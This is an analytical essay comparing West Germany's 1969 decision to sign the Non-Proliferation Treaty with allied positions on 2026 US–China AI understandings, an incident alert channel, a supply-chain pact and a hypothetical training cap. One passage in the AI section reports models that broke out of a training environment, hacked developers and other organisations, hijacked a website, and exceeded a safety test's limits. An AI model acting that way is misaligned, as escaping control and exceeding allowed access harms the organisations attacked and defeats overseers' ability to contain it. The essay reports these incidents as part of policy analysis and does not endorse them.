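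Kiesinger's own government was divided over the treaty. Strauss was still threatening to resign and end the coalition if Bonn signed. According to the documents that Lutsch introduces for the Wilson Center, Strauss had also told friends in his party in 1968 that he would break up the joint parliamentary group with Kiesinger's Christian Democrats. Stoltenberg, the science minister, also strongly opposed the treaty. At the end of January, Brandt published an article in favour of signing. Kiesinger could not please both sides before an election, and waiting kept the coalition together until it was no longer needed.

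In July 1969 the Nixon administration reviewed its approach and concluded that the treaty no longer caused friction between Washington and Bonn, but that West Germany was no closer to signing. Kiesinger had resisted Johnson's persuasion for nearly seven months after the treaty opened for signature, and six months of Nixon's patience had not moved him either. This evidence covers only one chancellor and two presidents, and the Czechoslovak crisis complicates the comparison, but it is hard to find a point at which American pressure changed the date of the signature.

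### Did the superpowers enforce their bargain?

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, treat the treaty as a deal between the superpowers directed at all other states. They argue that neither of two common accounts explains the treaty alone. In one, it is a grand bargain that most states join because their neighbours stay without the bomb and they get access to civilian nuclear technology. In the other, it is a cartel whose members protect their own position by forcing outsiders to comply. Coe and Vaynman argue that some states will not give up the bomb willingly, so the superpowers must cooperate to coerce them. But coercion is burdensome, and the superpowers can sustain it only if most other states comply voluntarily.

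The model also explains why enemies would cooperate. A superpower might be tempted to let an ally have the bomb to strengthen its own side, but both had learned that allies with nuclear weapons become harder to manage. China exploded its first bomb in 1964, after it had quarrelled with Moscow, and France left NATO's military command six years after its first test. Each superpower therefore had reason to restrain its allies, and more reason if it could count on the other to do the same.

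In 1969 Moscow expected Washington to get West Germany to sign the treaty. On 1 April the Soviet diplomat Vasili Kuznetsov complained to William Rogers, Nixon's secretary of state, that some officials in Bonn had said they favoured signing, and then the chancellor had announced that the foreign minister had no right to say so. Kuznetsov said that American negotiators had assured the Soviets that West Germany would join, and that the United States had the main responsibility for getting it to do so. On 27 May the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to Nixon to protest that Washington was not using its influence.

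Kuznetsov's complaint came close to openly describing a collusive bargain, and Kiesinger would have found it a striking confirmation of his speech of February 1967. Yet what happened next fits the model badly. The Nixon administration pressed Moscow rather than Bonn, telling the Soviets that some assurance about the United Nations Charter would make it much easier for West Germany to sign. Nixon also warned the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, against causing trouble over Berlin while the Senate was considering the treaty.

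In early April the Americans proposed that the two superpowers deposit their ratification papers at the same time. This would stop Moscow from waiting until the United States was bound and then rejecting the American interpretations of the treaty, on which Bonn relied heavily. The Germans welcomed the idea. It also meant that West Germany, which Kiesinger had described as the superpowers' victim, could hold up the treaty for both of them, because the Soviet Union would not ratify without a German signature and the United States would not ratify without the Soviet Union.

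A defender of the model could reply that the coercion had already taken place, when Washington and Moscow settled Article I and wrote a rule on nuclear supplies that would hurt any country outside the treaty. This reply has some merit, since the reactor fuel problem that worried Hauber is the kind of harm that two suppliers can impose only by acting together. But the model was tested on superpower reactions to many states that failed to join or comply, and a general pattern of that kind can hold without fitting every case. The model explains well why the treaty took the form it did and why Moscow cared so much about West Germany's signature. It does little to explain why Bonn signed in November 1969 rather than a year earlier or later, since the superpowers had agreed on the text long before.

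### Why Brandt signed

Brandt told Kiesinger in July 1968 that signing would help détente and that each week of delay without good cause did damage that a later signature would not repair. He expected a prompt signature to win goodwill among West Germany's allies and in the Third World, deprive Moscow and East Berlin of a propaganda weapon, and settle a point that the Soviets always raised. He also wanted to sign early so that Bonn would not appear to sign under duress. He thought that a delay would bring pressure from East and West, and that nationalists would then accuse the government of giving in to it.

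The parties did differ over the treaty, but less consistently than this suggests. *Cablegram from Embassy in Bonn to Department of External Affairs* (1968), an Australian diplomatic report of 29 August, describes alarm about West Germany's safety from the chancellor down, and that autumn leading Social Democrats told the Americans that they too could not join for the time being. Few politicians in any party liked the treaty. Lutsch quotes an American diplomat who wrote in 1967 that "there is not one who supports the NPT" among the 50 or 60 leading figures in Bonn. Brandt differed from the others because he wanted something from the Soviet Union that the treaty would help him get.

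Willy Brandt wanted an agreement with Moscow that would ease relations with East Germany and the rest of eastern Europe, a policy that became known as *Ostpolitik*. On 22 September 1969, six days before the election, he told Gromyko that a new government would sign the treaty and would not make its signature depend on Soviet ratification. Gromyko told Rogers the same day and asked what the Germans really meant.

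Kiesinger's Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies remained the largest group after the election, but the Social Democrats and Free Democrats together had a narrow majority, 254 of the 496 voting seats, and formed a government on 21 October. Before the new government took office, Brandt's adviser Egon Bahr went to Washington, gave Kissinger a timetable for signing, and promised that the delegation Bonn was about to send would not raise new problems.

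Kiesinger's government had refused to sign without some Soviet assurance about the enemy-state articles of the United Nations Charter. Brandt, his successor, then dropped this condition and moved the matter into separate talks with Moscow on renouncing force. In response, the Soviets toned down their propaganda against West Germany, apparently because they saw that threats would help the treaty's opponents. In early November they accepted the American plan for joint ratification.

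German and American officials went through the remaining questions in Washington from 29 to 31 October. The Americans agreed to issue a statement when Bonn signed, rejecting any Soviet right of intervention, confirming that NATO protected West Germany, and repeating that Johnson's interpretations of the treaty still stood. These assurances were useful to Brandt in parliament, where the new opposition was attacking him. But the Nixon administration had already given most of them to Kiesinger, and the Germans had told Washington before the talks that they needed no new assurance. Kiesinger could have signed in the spring if he had lacked only reassurance.

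The debate in parliament delayed Brandt by a few weeks, but he still wanted to sign by the end of November, partly to advance his eastern policy and partly because European Community leaders were meeting in The Hague in December. West Germany and its partners had to agree on how to negotiate with the International Atomic Energy Agency over inspections, and he wanted to raise this as the head of a government that had signed. On 19 November, Nixon told Kissinger that he meant to get the silly thing signed, announce it and be done with it, since they would get the credit anyway. Nixon and the Soviet leaders completed ratification on 24 November, and West Germany signed four days later, adding a note and a declaration that set out its conditions.

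The timing and most of the German papers therefore support German choice over the other explanations. But others had narrowed Brandt's options. West Germany could not build a bomb without endangering NATO, and it could no longer change Articles I and II. Lutsch finds a widespread belief in Bonn that there was no real alternative to joining in the end. Moscow gained most from the signature, and it could also give Brandt what he most wanted in return. If one outside power's leverage did more than another's to produce a signature in 1969, it was probably the Soviet Union's.

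### If Kiesinger had stayed in office

If the Free Democrats had joined Kiesinger instead, his party would still have needed Strauss, who had staked his place in the cabinet on keeping West Germany out of the treaty. It seems unlikely that Kiesinger and Strauss would have signed that autumn. Hauber expected continued pressure to wear Bonn down, and West Germany could plausibly have signed later on stiffer conditions. The strongest argument for a modest American role is that the pressure may have made a signature likely at some point, whoever governed.

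Hauber's forecast, however, assumed that the treaty would come into force without West Germany and that the number of members would then put pressure on Bonn to join. The Soviet Union's refusal to ratify without Bonn made this doubtful. While Kiesinger hesitated, joint ratification would have stalled, and other states that were watching the superpowers and West Germany would have had a reason to wait too. Both superpowers might then have blamed Bonn for holding up the treaty, but it would not have been isolated outside a treaty that nearly everyone else had joined. Because Brandt had a majority of twelve seats, Nixon never had to test whether a Christian Democratic chancellor could withstand that blame for long.

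## What have the United States and China agreed about AI, and what have allies said?

American and Soviet negotiators argued for weeks over single words of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and China have so far agreed on much less about artificial intelligence (AI). They have agreed on two statements about keeping humans in charge of weapons, a government dialogue, and a plan for a line for warning each other of accidents. Allied governments took no part in the US-China talks, just as Bonn took no part in the US-Soviet talks of 1966. Washington has instead asked its allies to join a pact on protecting AI supply chains.

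### Human control of nuclear weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, alongside the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the White House, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and they wanted armed forces to develop AI prudently and responsibly. They signed no agreement on this, and Biden left office two months later.

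The two governments did not define control either. A president who orders a launch is literally in control, even if software picked the targets and judged that enemy missiles were coming. The commitment covered only the decision to use the weapons, but armed forces are more likely to use AI in warning systems and target planning first. Neither government could check that the other was complying, because that would have meant inspecting the most secret parts of its command system.

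America's allies had little to object to, because in Lima Xi accepted part of a position that Washington already shared with them. In a paper for the 2022 NPT review conference, Britain and France had joined the United States in a broader commitment to keep humans involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2024 about 60 countries endorsed similar language at a conference on military AI in Seoul. China attended but did not endorse it.

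Biden's officials also held one round of talks with China on AI risks, in Geneva in May 2024. The two governments did not hold another until September 2026, during President Donald Trump's second term.

### A warning line for accidents

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported that the dialogue was meant to cover the risks of the most powerful models and the tensions caused by competition over them.

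Several accidents that summer made the risks easier to picture. Dylan Welch describes them in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. In July a group of OpenAI's models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic later found that its models had compromised three other organisations that month. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also went beyond the limits of a safety test, so the problem affected developers in both countries.

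Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, in Manhattan on 20 September. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" (Sedensky 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The two sides agreed to keep talking about AI safety (Lim and Kok 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The discussion excluded American export controls, which limit China's access to the advanced chips used to train models. Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

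Beijing accepted within a week. Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the next day the two governments announced that they would establish a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating. The channel rests on these announcements; the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group.

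By mid-November the channel still did not exist. On 10 November Bessent told a gala in New York that the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before their release and how to keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the governments also planned to exchange their best methods of testing models. They expected to hold another round of talks that month. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that their public statements had not specified how serious an incident must be to require a warning, who would staff the channel, or what either side would do after an alert.

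The threshold for a warning will be hard to agree on. A warning shows a rival a weakness in the model or in the networks the model attacked, so each government will want to be sure before it sends one. By then the warning may be too late to help. A low threshold would produce earlier warnings but also many trivial ones, since companies test models constantly. The governments also depend on private firms, which are not parties to the arrangement, to tell them what has happened.

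The plan would not limit what either country can build, which is probably why they could agree on it so quickly. It also has no obvious role for other countries. Welch's list of incidents includes OpenAI agents that hijacked a German website, and Britain's AI Security Institute published its own report on an AI agent that misbehaved in a test. A Chinese or American model could easily do its worst damage in a third country, and the announced plan would not oblige either government to tell that country.

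### Shenzhen and military AI

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting that year's APEC summit. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that they held hands and hugged briefly but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Trump told the APEC leaders the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control.

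The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him more fully as saying that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". SI stands for "super intelligence", the American administration's term for AI.

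This goes further than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. Bessent described two different rules. One would require humans to take part in any military decision that uses AI, so neither country could let a warship's guns fire automatically at incoming missiles, as some guns already can. The other would cover only major actions, so it would allow those guns and perhaps also a swarm of drones that chooses its own targets in a small operation. Bessent did not say where a major action begins or how much a human must do. For example, an officer who approves a list of fifty targets in a minute has taken part in the decision, though the software has made most of it.

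The treasury secretary, who has no military command, made the terms public in a television interview. Armed forces would have to change their orders and doctrine for the understanding to have much effect. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained by 28 November how it would work. The understanding is best seen as a political statement by two presidents that legally binds neither country and does not cover other armies. Armies that train to fight beside the Americans, such as South Korea's and Japan's, would still need to know what the Americans had ruled out.

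### Allies who want more, and allies who feel left out

European leaders had pressed for restraint on AI before the Washington summit. On 16 September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, endorsed "pacing", which means slowing the development of the most advanced models so that safety research can catch up. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for it that month. Eight EU member states also backed a call at the United Nations for control of such models. So the Europeans were complaining partly that Washington and Beijing were agreeing on too little.

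Neither superpower wanted to slow down AI development. Trump rejected the idea, and the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal as fearmongering. The economist Alicia García Herrero explains the Chinese refusal in an opinion article for the *Brussels Times*, García Herrero (2026), *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. She argues that a slowdown that also bound China would freeze the race while the Americans still led. China is closing the gap in models and adding electricity supply much faster than the United States, so it would be accepting limits just as its advantages began to matter.

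The title of García Herrero's article refers to every country except the United States and China. She complains that Europe has "no seat at the AI table", even when others discuss a policy that it supports and has the laws to carry out. The European Union's AI Act already provides for testing models and reporting incidents. She foresees the United States and China managing their accidents between themselves, with one club for America's allies and another for the developing countries that China is courting. China had founded a World AI Cooperation Organization for that purpose on 29 July. She expects Brussels to be left regulating products that Europe does not make.

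García Herrero is right about the seat, but she may be too pessimistic about the law. The AI Act applies to any company that offers its models in the European Union, including American and Chinese ones, and the makers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the Commission. Brussels might therefore learn of some accidents from the companies. It would have no right to reports about a model that a laboratory was still testing in California or Hangzhou, and some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during training or testing.

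It is not clear how much Washington told its allies about the talks with Beijing, or when. Governments usually brief each other in private, and an ally that received a full account would have little reason to announce it. García Herrero's complaint is that Europe has no place in the talks, and a briefing would not give it one.

Other analysts expected the summit to produce little for allies to be left out of. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, collected forecasts from fellows of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, just before the summit. Kevin Allison expected "a working group, hotline, or framework for future talks" at best, because the two governments mean different things by risk and Beijing cares most about protecting the Communist Party. The summit produced roughly that. Elly Rostoum noted that little survives of the two countries' mid-2010s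 agreement to stop hacking each other. Emily Otto was more hopeful, because neither government wants to lose control of an AI system that improves itself.

Shannon Tiezzi, editor of the magazine *The Diplomat*, adds a practical reason for caution in Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues (2026), *The outcomes and potential implications of the Trump-Xi Summit 2.0*. Trump and Xi agreed in May to set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The Board of Trade produced nothing until September, and the Board of Investment has still produced nothing. If the incident channel follows the same course, it will open late or not at all.

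The most favourable comments come from people who value the contact itself more than the substance of the talks. Welch thinks expectations should be low, but that talks now could lay the groundwork for more serious coordination once the dangers become plainer. Kelly and colleagues argue in the title of their article that, before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". The experts whom Lim and Kok consulted saw room for cooperation on weaknesses the two countries share, such as cybersecurity. This limited case for talking seems right, since a telephone line is much easier to set up before an emergency than during one, and does allies no harm if it works.

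Björn Jerdén, who directs the Swedish National China Centre, calls the AI dialogue and the channel progress in cooperation, but notes that the Americans announced no easing of export controls, which Xi also wanted from his visit. He also points to Taiwan, which depends on American arms to deter a Chinese attack. After the May summit, Trump said he was holding back an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion and called it a negotiating chip. Jerdén finds no public sign that Trump made any new concession on Taiwan in September. Even so, governments that rely on American protection had heard him say this about a partner's weapons, and the officials who handle the AI talks also handle the trade bargain with China.

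### The supply-chain pact

Four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, an agreement on protecting the supply chains behind AI. The other signatories were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the State Department, the *Financial Times* and Euronews. News reports such as Pajhwok Afghan News' *US, nine allies sign pact to secure AI supply chains* (2026) called all nine allies, but only Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea have mutual defence treaties with the United States.

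The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative to make partner countries less dependent on China for chips, minerals and energy. The signatories promised to diversify their suppliers and to work together against economic coercion and supply disruptions. They also agreed to better protect sensitive AI technology that would give an adversary a considerable military or intelligence advantage, as 박 (2026) reports in *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*, a South Korean article based on the *Financial Times*.

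The initiative's scope is very wide. "Sensitive technology" covers software, materials and know-how, as well as the parts, raw materials and equipment used to make them. "Critical infrastructure" ranges from ports and power systems to digital platforms. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads the initiative, said that one country may design a chip, another may build the machines that make it, and a third may own the port that ships it. He stressed that the partners now treated the security of all this as a shared responsibility.

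The partners plan five working groups, on subjects that include supply-chain cooperation and technology security, but they do not yet have a common list of technologies to control or a binding system of export restrictions against China.

The European Union had joined Pax Silica in June, over French objections. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, cites a Euronews report that French critics called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe". The Commission called the June declaration a political statement with no legal force. It could not sign the new declaration in San Francisco on 15 November, because the member states had authorised it to negotiate only four days earlier and had not yet agreed among themselves. American officials expected the Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to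 sign later that week.

Some EU member states objected that the text's definitions were so loose that Washington could use them to press its partners into new restrictions on trade with China. They had reason to worry, because early in 2025 the Biden administration had drawn up rules that gave some EU countries less access to advanced chips than others. The Trump administration withdrew those rules before they took effect.

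The other objection was to the term "super intelligence". The Commission wanted a note saying that it took the term to mean artificial intelligence, which is what EU law regulates, and the final text has a footnote to that effect for some participants. According to the White House, Trump and Xi had agreed in September to use the term.

The Chinese foreign ministry responded to the pact on 16 November by calling AI the common wealth of humanity and objecting to "closed and exclusive small circles". But Xi received Trump warmly three days later, so the pact evidently did not stop the talks. In 박's interpretation, the United States timed the pact to show, with allies beside it, that it still meant to limit China's influence over the AI supply chain. Signing was a way for Japan, South Korea and Britain to have some part in American policy towards China, though their signatures do not show what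 they thought of the incident channel or the understanding on military AI. How much they lose from the pact will depend on the working groups. If these produce a common control list, a South Korean chip maker or a Japanese supplier of manufacturing equipment could lose Chinese customers under rules its government helped write.

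## Would allies read a US–China agreement on AI as Bonn read the treaty?

When West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), it gave up a right that Britain kept and accepted inspections that Britain could refuse. Nothing Washington and Beijing have agreed about AI works this way, because allies have nothing to sign and no inspectors to admit. The incident channel would oblige the two governments to warn each other, and the understandings on human control concern their own armed forces. The closest Cold War equivalent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, which placed no duty on other countries.

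Some reactions have nevertheless sounded like Bonn's in 1967. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman calls the November meeting in Shenzhen, which Vladimir Putin also attended, the "Yalta 2.0" summit. At Yalta in 1945 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain discussed Europe's future without most Europeans. Rachman thinks the leaders in Shenzhen agreed nothing significant, but he still calls the occasion "chilling". In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) complains that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed.

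Kuentzel found that the memory of Potsdam lay behind much of the German anger in 1967, and the memory of Yalta is very similar. But Bonn's anger had consequences because Washington wanted a West German signature. How well the comparison applies to AI depends on what an agreement would require of allies.

### Which agreements would put duties on allies?

If the two governments agreed to restrict sales of AI chips or chipmaking machines to third countries, firms in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would lose customers, and their governments would have to enforce the restrictions. If they agreed to keep their strongest models at home, allies would have nothing to enforce but would lose access to the best systems.

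A ban on exporting the strongest models would resemble the NPT most closely. The United States and China would keep what they had and promise not to pass it on, as the nuclear powers did under Article I. They might accept it fairly easily, since they would lose export income but no capability. Washington has already tried such a ban alone. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment article by Winter-Levy and two colleagues (2026), describes how this affected Mythos, then Anthropic's most advanced model. The company had given access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the American government ordered it to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The government also held back a new OpenAI model, and later lifted both restrictions.

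A cap on training new models would put the heaviest duties on allies. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one in detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to prevent the development of AI much smarter than people until someone can do it safely. Their draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs while adjusting a model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and smaller runs would not. Any cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building.

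Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. The figure of sixteen chips therefore makes sense, because nobody could quickly train a forbidden model on unmonitored chips. But on past trends, better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without asking. This is why the draft also restricts research that would lead to stronger general-purpose models.

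An ally that joined would have to ban large runs by its own companies, report the medium-sized ones in advance, and move its bigger clusters into declared buildings within 120 days. It would also need approval for every planned transfer of AI chips. A medium-sized run could start only after on-site inspectors representing the United States and China had both approved it in writing.

Bonn would have found some of these terms harder to accept than the NPT's. Foster assured Brandt that a country could object to an inspector's nationality, but under this draft a French or Japanese laboratory could not refuse the Chinese inspector who would check its training code. Bonn also won a rule that amendments bind only the states that ratify them. Under the draft, the United States and China would be the initial members of an executive council, each with a veto, and could jointly change the limits for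 everyone.

But the United States and China would accept the same cap and inspections as everyone else, whereas the nuclear powers accepted neither under the NPT.

| | NPT, as Bonn met it | US–China understandings on AI, 2026 | Training cap drafted by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What third countries give up | Making or receiving nuclear weapons | Nothing | Large training runs and some research |
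| What the two powers give up | Passing nuclear weapons to others | Some secrecy about accidents and some freedom in using military AI | Large training runs and some research |
| Who admits inspectors | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Nobody | Every member |
| Who can change the terms | Each state decides whether an amendment binds it | Washington and Beijing | Washington and Beijing, for everyone |
| Cost of staying out | Trouble buying reactor fuel | None | No AI chips, and possibly sanctions |

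### What could Washington withhold?

Johnson's officials had few ways to put limited pressure on Bonn. They could reduce the garrison, but a large cut would have weakened the front line that also protected American interests. Washington can cut off an ally's access to an AI model in a day and restore it a month later with little harm to American interests. Such a threat is believable because it is small, and because the American government carried it out in June 2026. The government also reviews new models before release, under a mechanism that the German Marshall Fund article calls nominally "voluntary", and could use the review to decide which foreign users get a model and when.

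The force of the threat depends on the gap between the best model and the next one a country can get, which Winter-Levy and his colleagues call the "frontier premium". That gap has become small at the cheaper end of the market. García Herrero reports that a year ago American models handled about 70 per cent of the tokens, or word fragments, sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. Their share is now closer to 30 per cent. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, charges $0.14 per million tokens read by its V4 Flash model, while OpenAI charges $5 for GPT-5.5, about 36 times as much. American companies still dominate the expensive end, where the most capable models are.

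An ally that loses an American model can therefore often buy a Chinese one, whereas Bonn had no second protector of comparable strength. Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how the rivalry gives bargaining power to "swing countries" such as Kazakhstan, which attracts both American and Chinese investment. A treaty between the two suppliers could end that bargaining power if both refused to sell chips or models to states outside it, because those states would have no other supplier. Hauber had a similar worry about reactor fuel in 1968.

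Washington's other forms of leverage are stronger but harder to use. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run much of the cloud computing that allied companies and ministries rent. Cutting off that service would halt ordinary business as well as AI, and few customers would trust an American provider again. Tariffs are easier to raise and lower, and Trump has threatened allies with them in disputes that had little to do with trade. Allies that heard him call Taiwan's arms package a negotiating chip may wonder whether their own protection could become part of an AI bargain. McNamara's threat over money gave Bonn similar reason to worry about the treaty.

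### What do allies hold in return?

West Germany could delay the NPT, but nobody needed German factories to enforce it, whereas a cap on AI training would depend on factories in allied and partner countries. Horowitz and Kahn write in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japanese companies supply essential equipment and materials. Scher and colleagues would verify their cap by tracking every new AI chip from the factory, so the Dutch and Taiwanese authorities would have to cooperate from the first day.

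This leverage has limits. Horowitz and Kahn expect it to be temporary, because Chinese companies have strong reasons to learn to make the same things. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington a legal say in where they go. Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter China, so it can hardly threaten to withhold chips from the United States. It is in much the same position as Bonn, which could have exchanged its dollars for gold but needed American soldiers more.

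Allies could also withhold their signatures, which Beijing would probably want. An American company facing a cap at home could train its next model in Britain, Japan or the Gulf. Chinese negotiators would worry about this as Soviet negotiators worried about warheads reaching West Germany through NATO. If China insisted that America's partners join, each partner would gain the kind of leverage Bonn had in 1969, when the Soviet Union would not ratify the NPT without West Germany's signature.

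### A hypothetical cap, negotiated in two different orders

Neither Washington nor Beijing is close to agreeing to cap AI training runs. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation of AI at the November summit. Xi has not agreed to slow development. Suppose a serious accident changed their minds and they adopted a cap much like the one Scher and colleagues propose. They would need the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea to control the supply of chips, and countries with AI laboratories, such as Britain and France, to admit inspectors.

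West Germany's experience offers two periods for comparison. The first is the 63 days between Rusk's decision on 18 October 1966 to go to Moscow first and McGhee's delivery of the text in Bonn on 20 December. It is about a week shorter if it ends when Rusk gave Brandt Article I in Paris. American and German diplomats met during those weeks, but the Americans did not share the new wording. The second period, nearly eleven months, ran from the reopening of the Geneva conference in February 1967 to the complete draft of 18 January 1968. Consulting allies took only part of that time. The dispute with Moscow over inspections also took time, and it left the drafts of August 1967 without an article on the subject.

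Delay would do more harm to an AI agreement. If methods kept improving at the past rate, a cap of 10²⁴ operations would in effect loosen by about a fifth in 63 days, which negotiators could ignore. After eleven months, it would allow models that had needed about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations at the start. DeepSeek's V3, which was near the leading edge in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A cap that Washington and Beijing had set to exclude such a model would almost allow it by the time they finished the text.

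| | Beijing first | Allies first |
|---|---|---|
| When allies see a text | After about 63 days | At the start |
| When Beijing sees a text | At the start | After the allies agree on one |
| Main danger | Countries that must enforce the cap resist it | Beijing rejects it as a Western plan |
| Precedent | Article I, autumn 1966 | American draft of August 1965 |

If Washington went to Beijing first, the two would probably settle the difficult definitions, such as what counts as a training run, before the Dutch government learned that the plan depended on its export licences. Like Bonn in 1967, the Dutch would then receive friendly explanations of a text they could no longer change much. The two governments would also need technical advice from chipmakers and AI companies, whose share prices would move on rumours. That would make secrecy harder than in 1966, when a handful of officials could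 read the cables.

Allies would probably support the aim of such an agreement. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models and a possible international oversight body. Allies would dispute the terms, as the civilian nuclear states did in 1967. They would object to Chinese inspectors in their laboratories and to limits that two other governments could change. Slow ratification would also do more harm than it did to the NPT. That treaty worked for five years before West Germany completed ratification, because Bonn was not building a bomb and could not have built one quickly. But a company with enough chips could finish a forbidden training run in months.

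The United States tried starting with its allies in the 1960s without success, though that approach sounds fairer. Its August 1965 draft suited Bonn, but Moscow would not accept it. A similar round today would let every participant ask for exceptions, and China would then receive a finished Western text. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. It did so because the plan seemed designed to preserve American nuclear dominance, according to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz (2025) reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*.

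Allies would not necessarily trust a text written among themselves either. At the G7 summit in France in June, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada was in favour but the meeting produced nothing binding. *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power* (Li, 2026) reports a worry that American strategic interests were increasingly shaping such rules.

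McDonnell advises American officials to negotiate with rivals in private and with few countries involved, drawing partly on the talks that produced Article I. This is good advice for reaching agreement with an adversary, but those talks left out governments that later had to accept the result. Leaving governments out would be a more serious problem with a cap, because they would also have to carry it out.

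Washington would do better to start with Beijing alone but bring allies in much sooner than Rusk brought in Bonn. By 17 November 1966, Rusk had good evidence that the Soviets were serious. That was 30 days after his decision and 18 days before Moscow chose the final wording of the clause on control. If he had told Bonn then, the Germans could still have argued about that wording.

In the hypothetical case, Washington could spend about a month finding out whether Beijing was serious. It could then show the text to the governments whose factories and inspectors it needed, and finish the wording after hearing from them. Some of the text would leak, and the talks might take several weeks longer. Those seem like small problems compared with reopening a finished agreement because the Dutch parliament refused to enforce it.

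### Is the NPT a good model for AI?

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the NPT and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) among the strongest precedents for binding AI rules, because they combine legal promises with technical checks. Scher and colleagues modelled their preamble on the treaty's, and note that 191 states have joined it. But they consider its record too weak for their purpose, because India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs outside the treaty and North Korea did so after leaving it. Scher and colleagues think a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large thermonuclear war.

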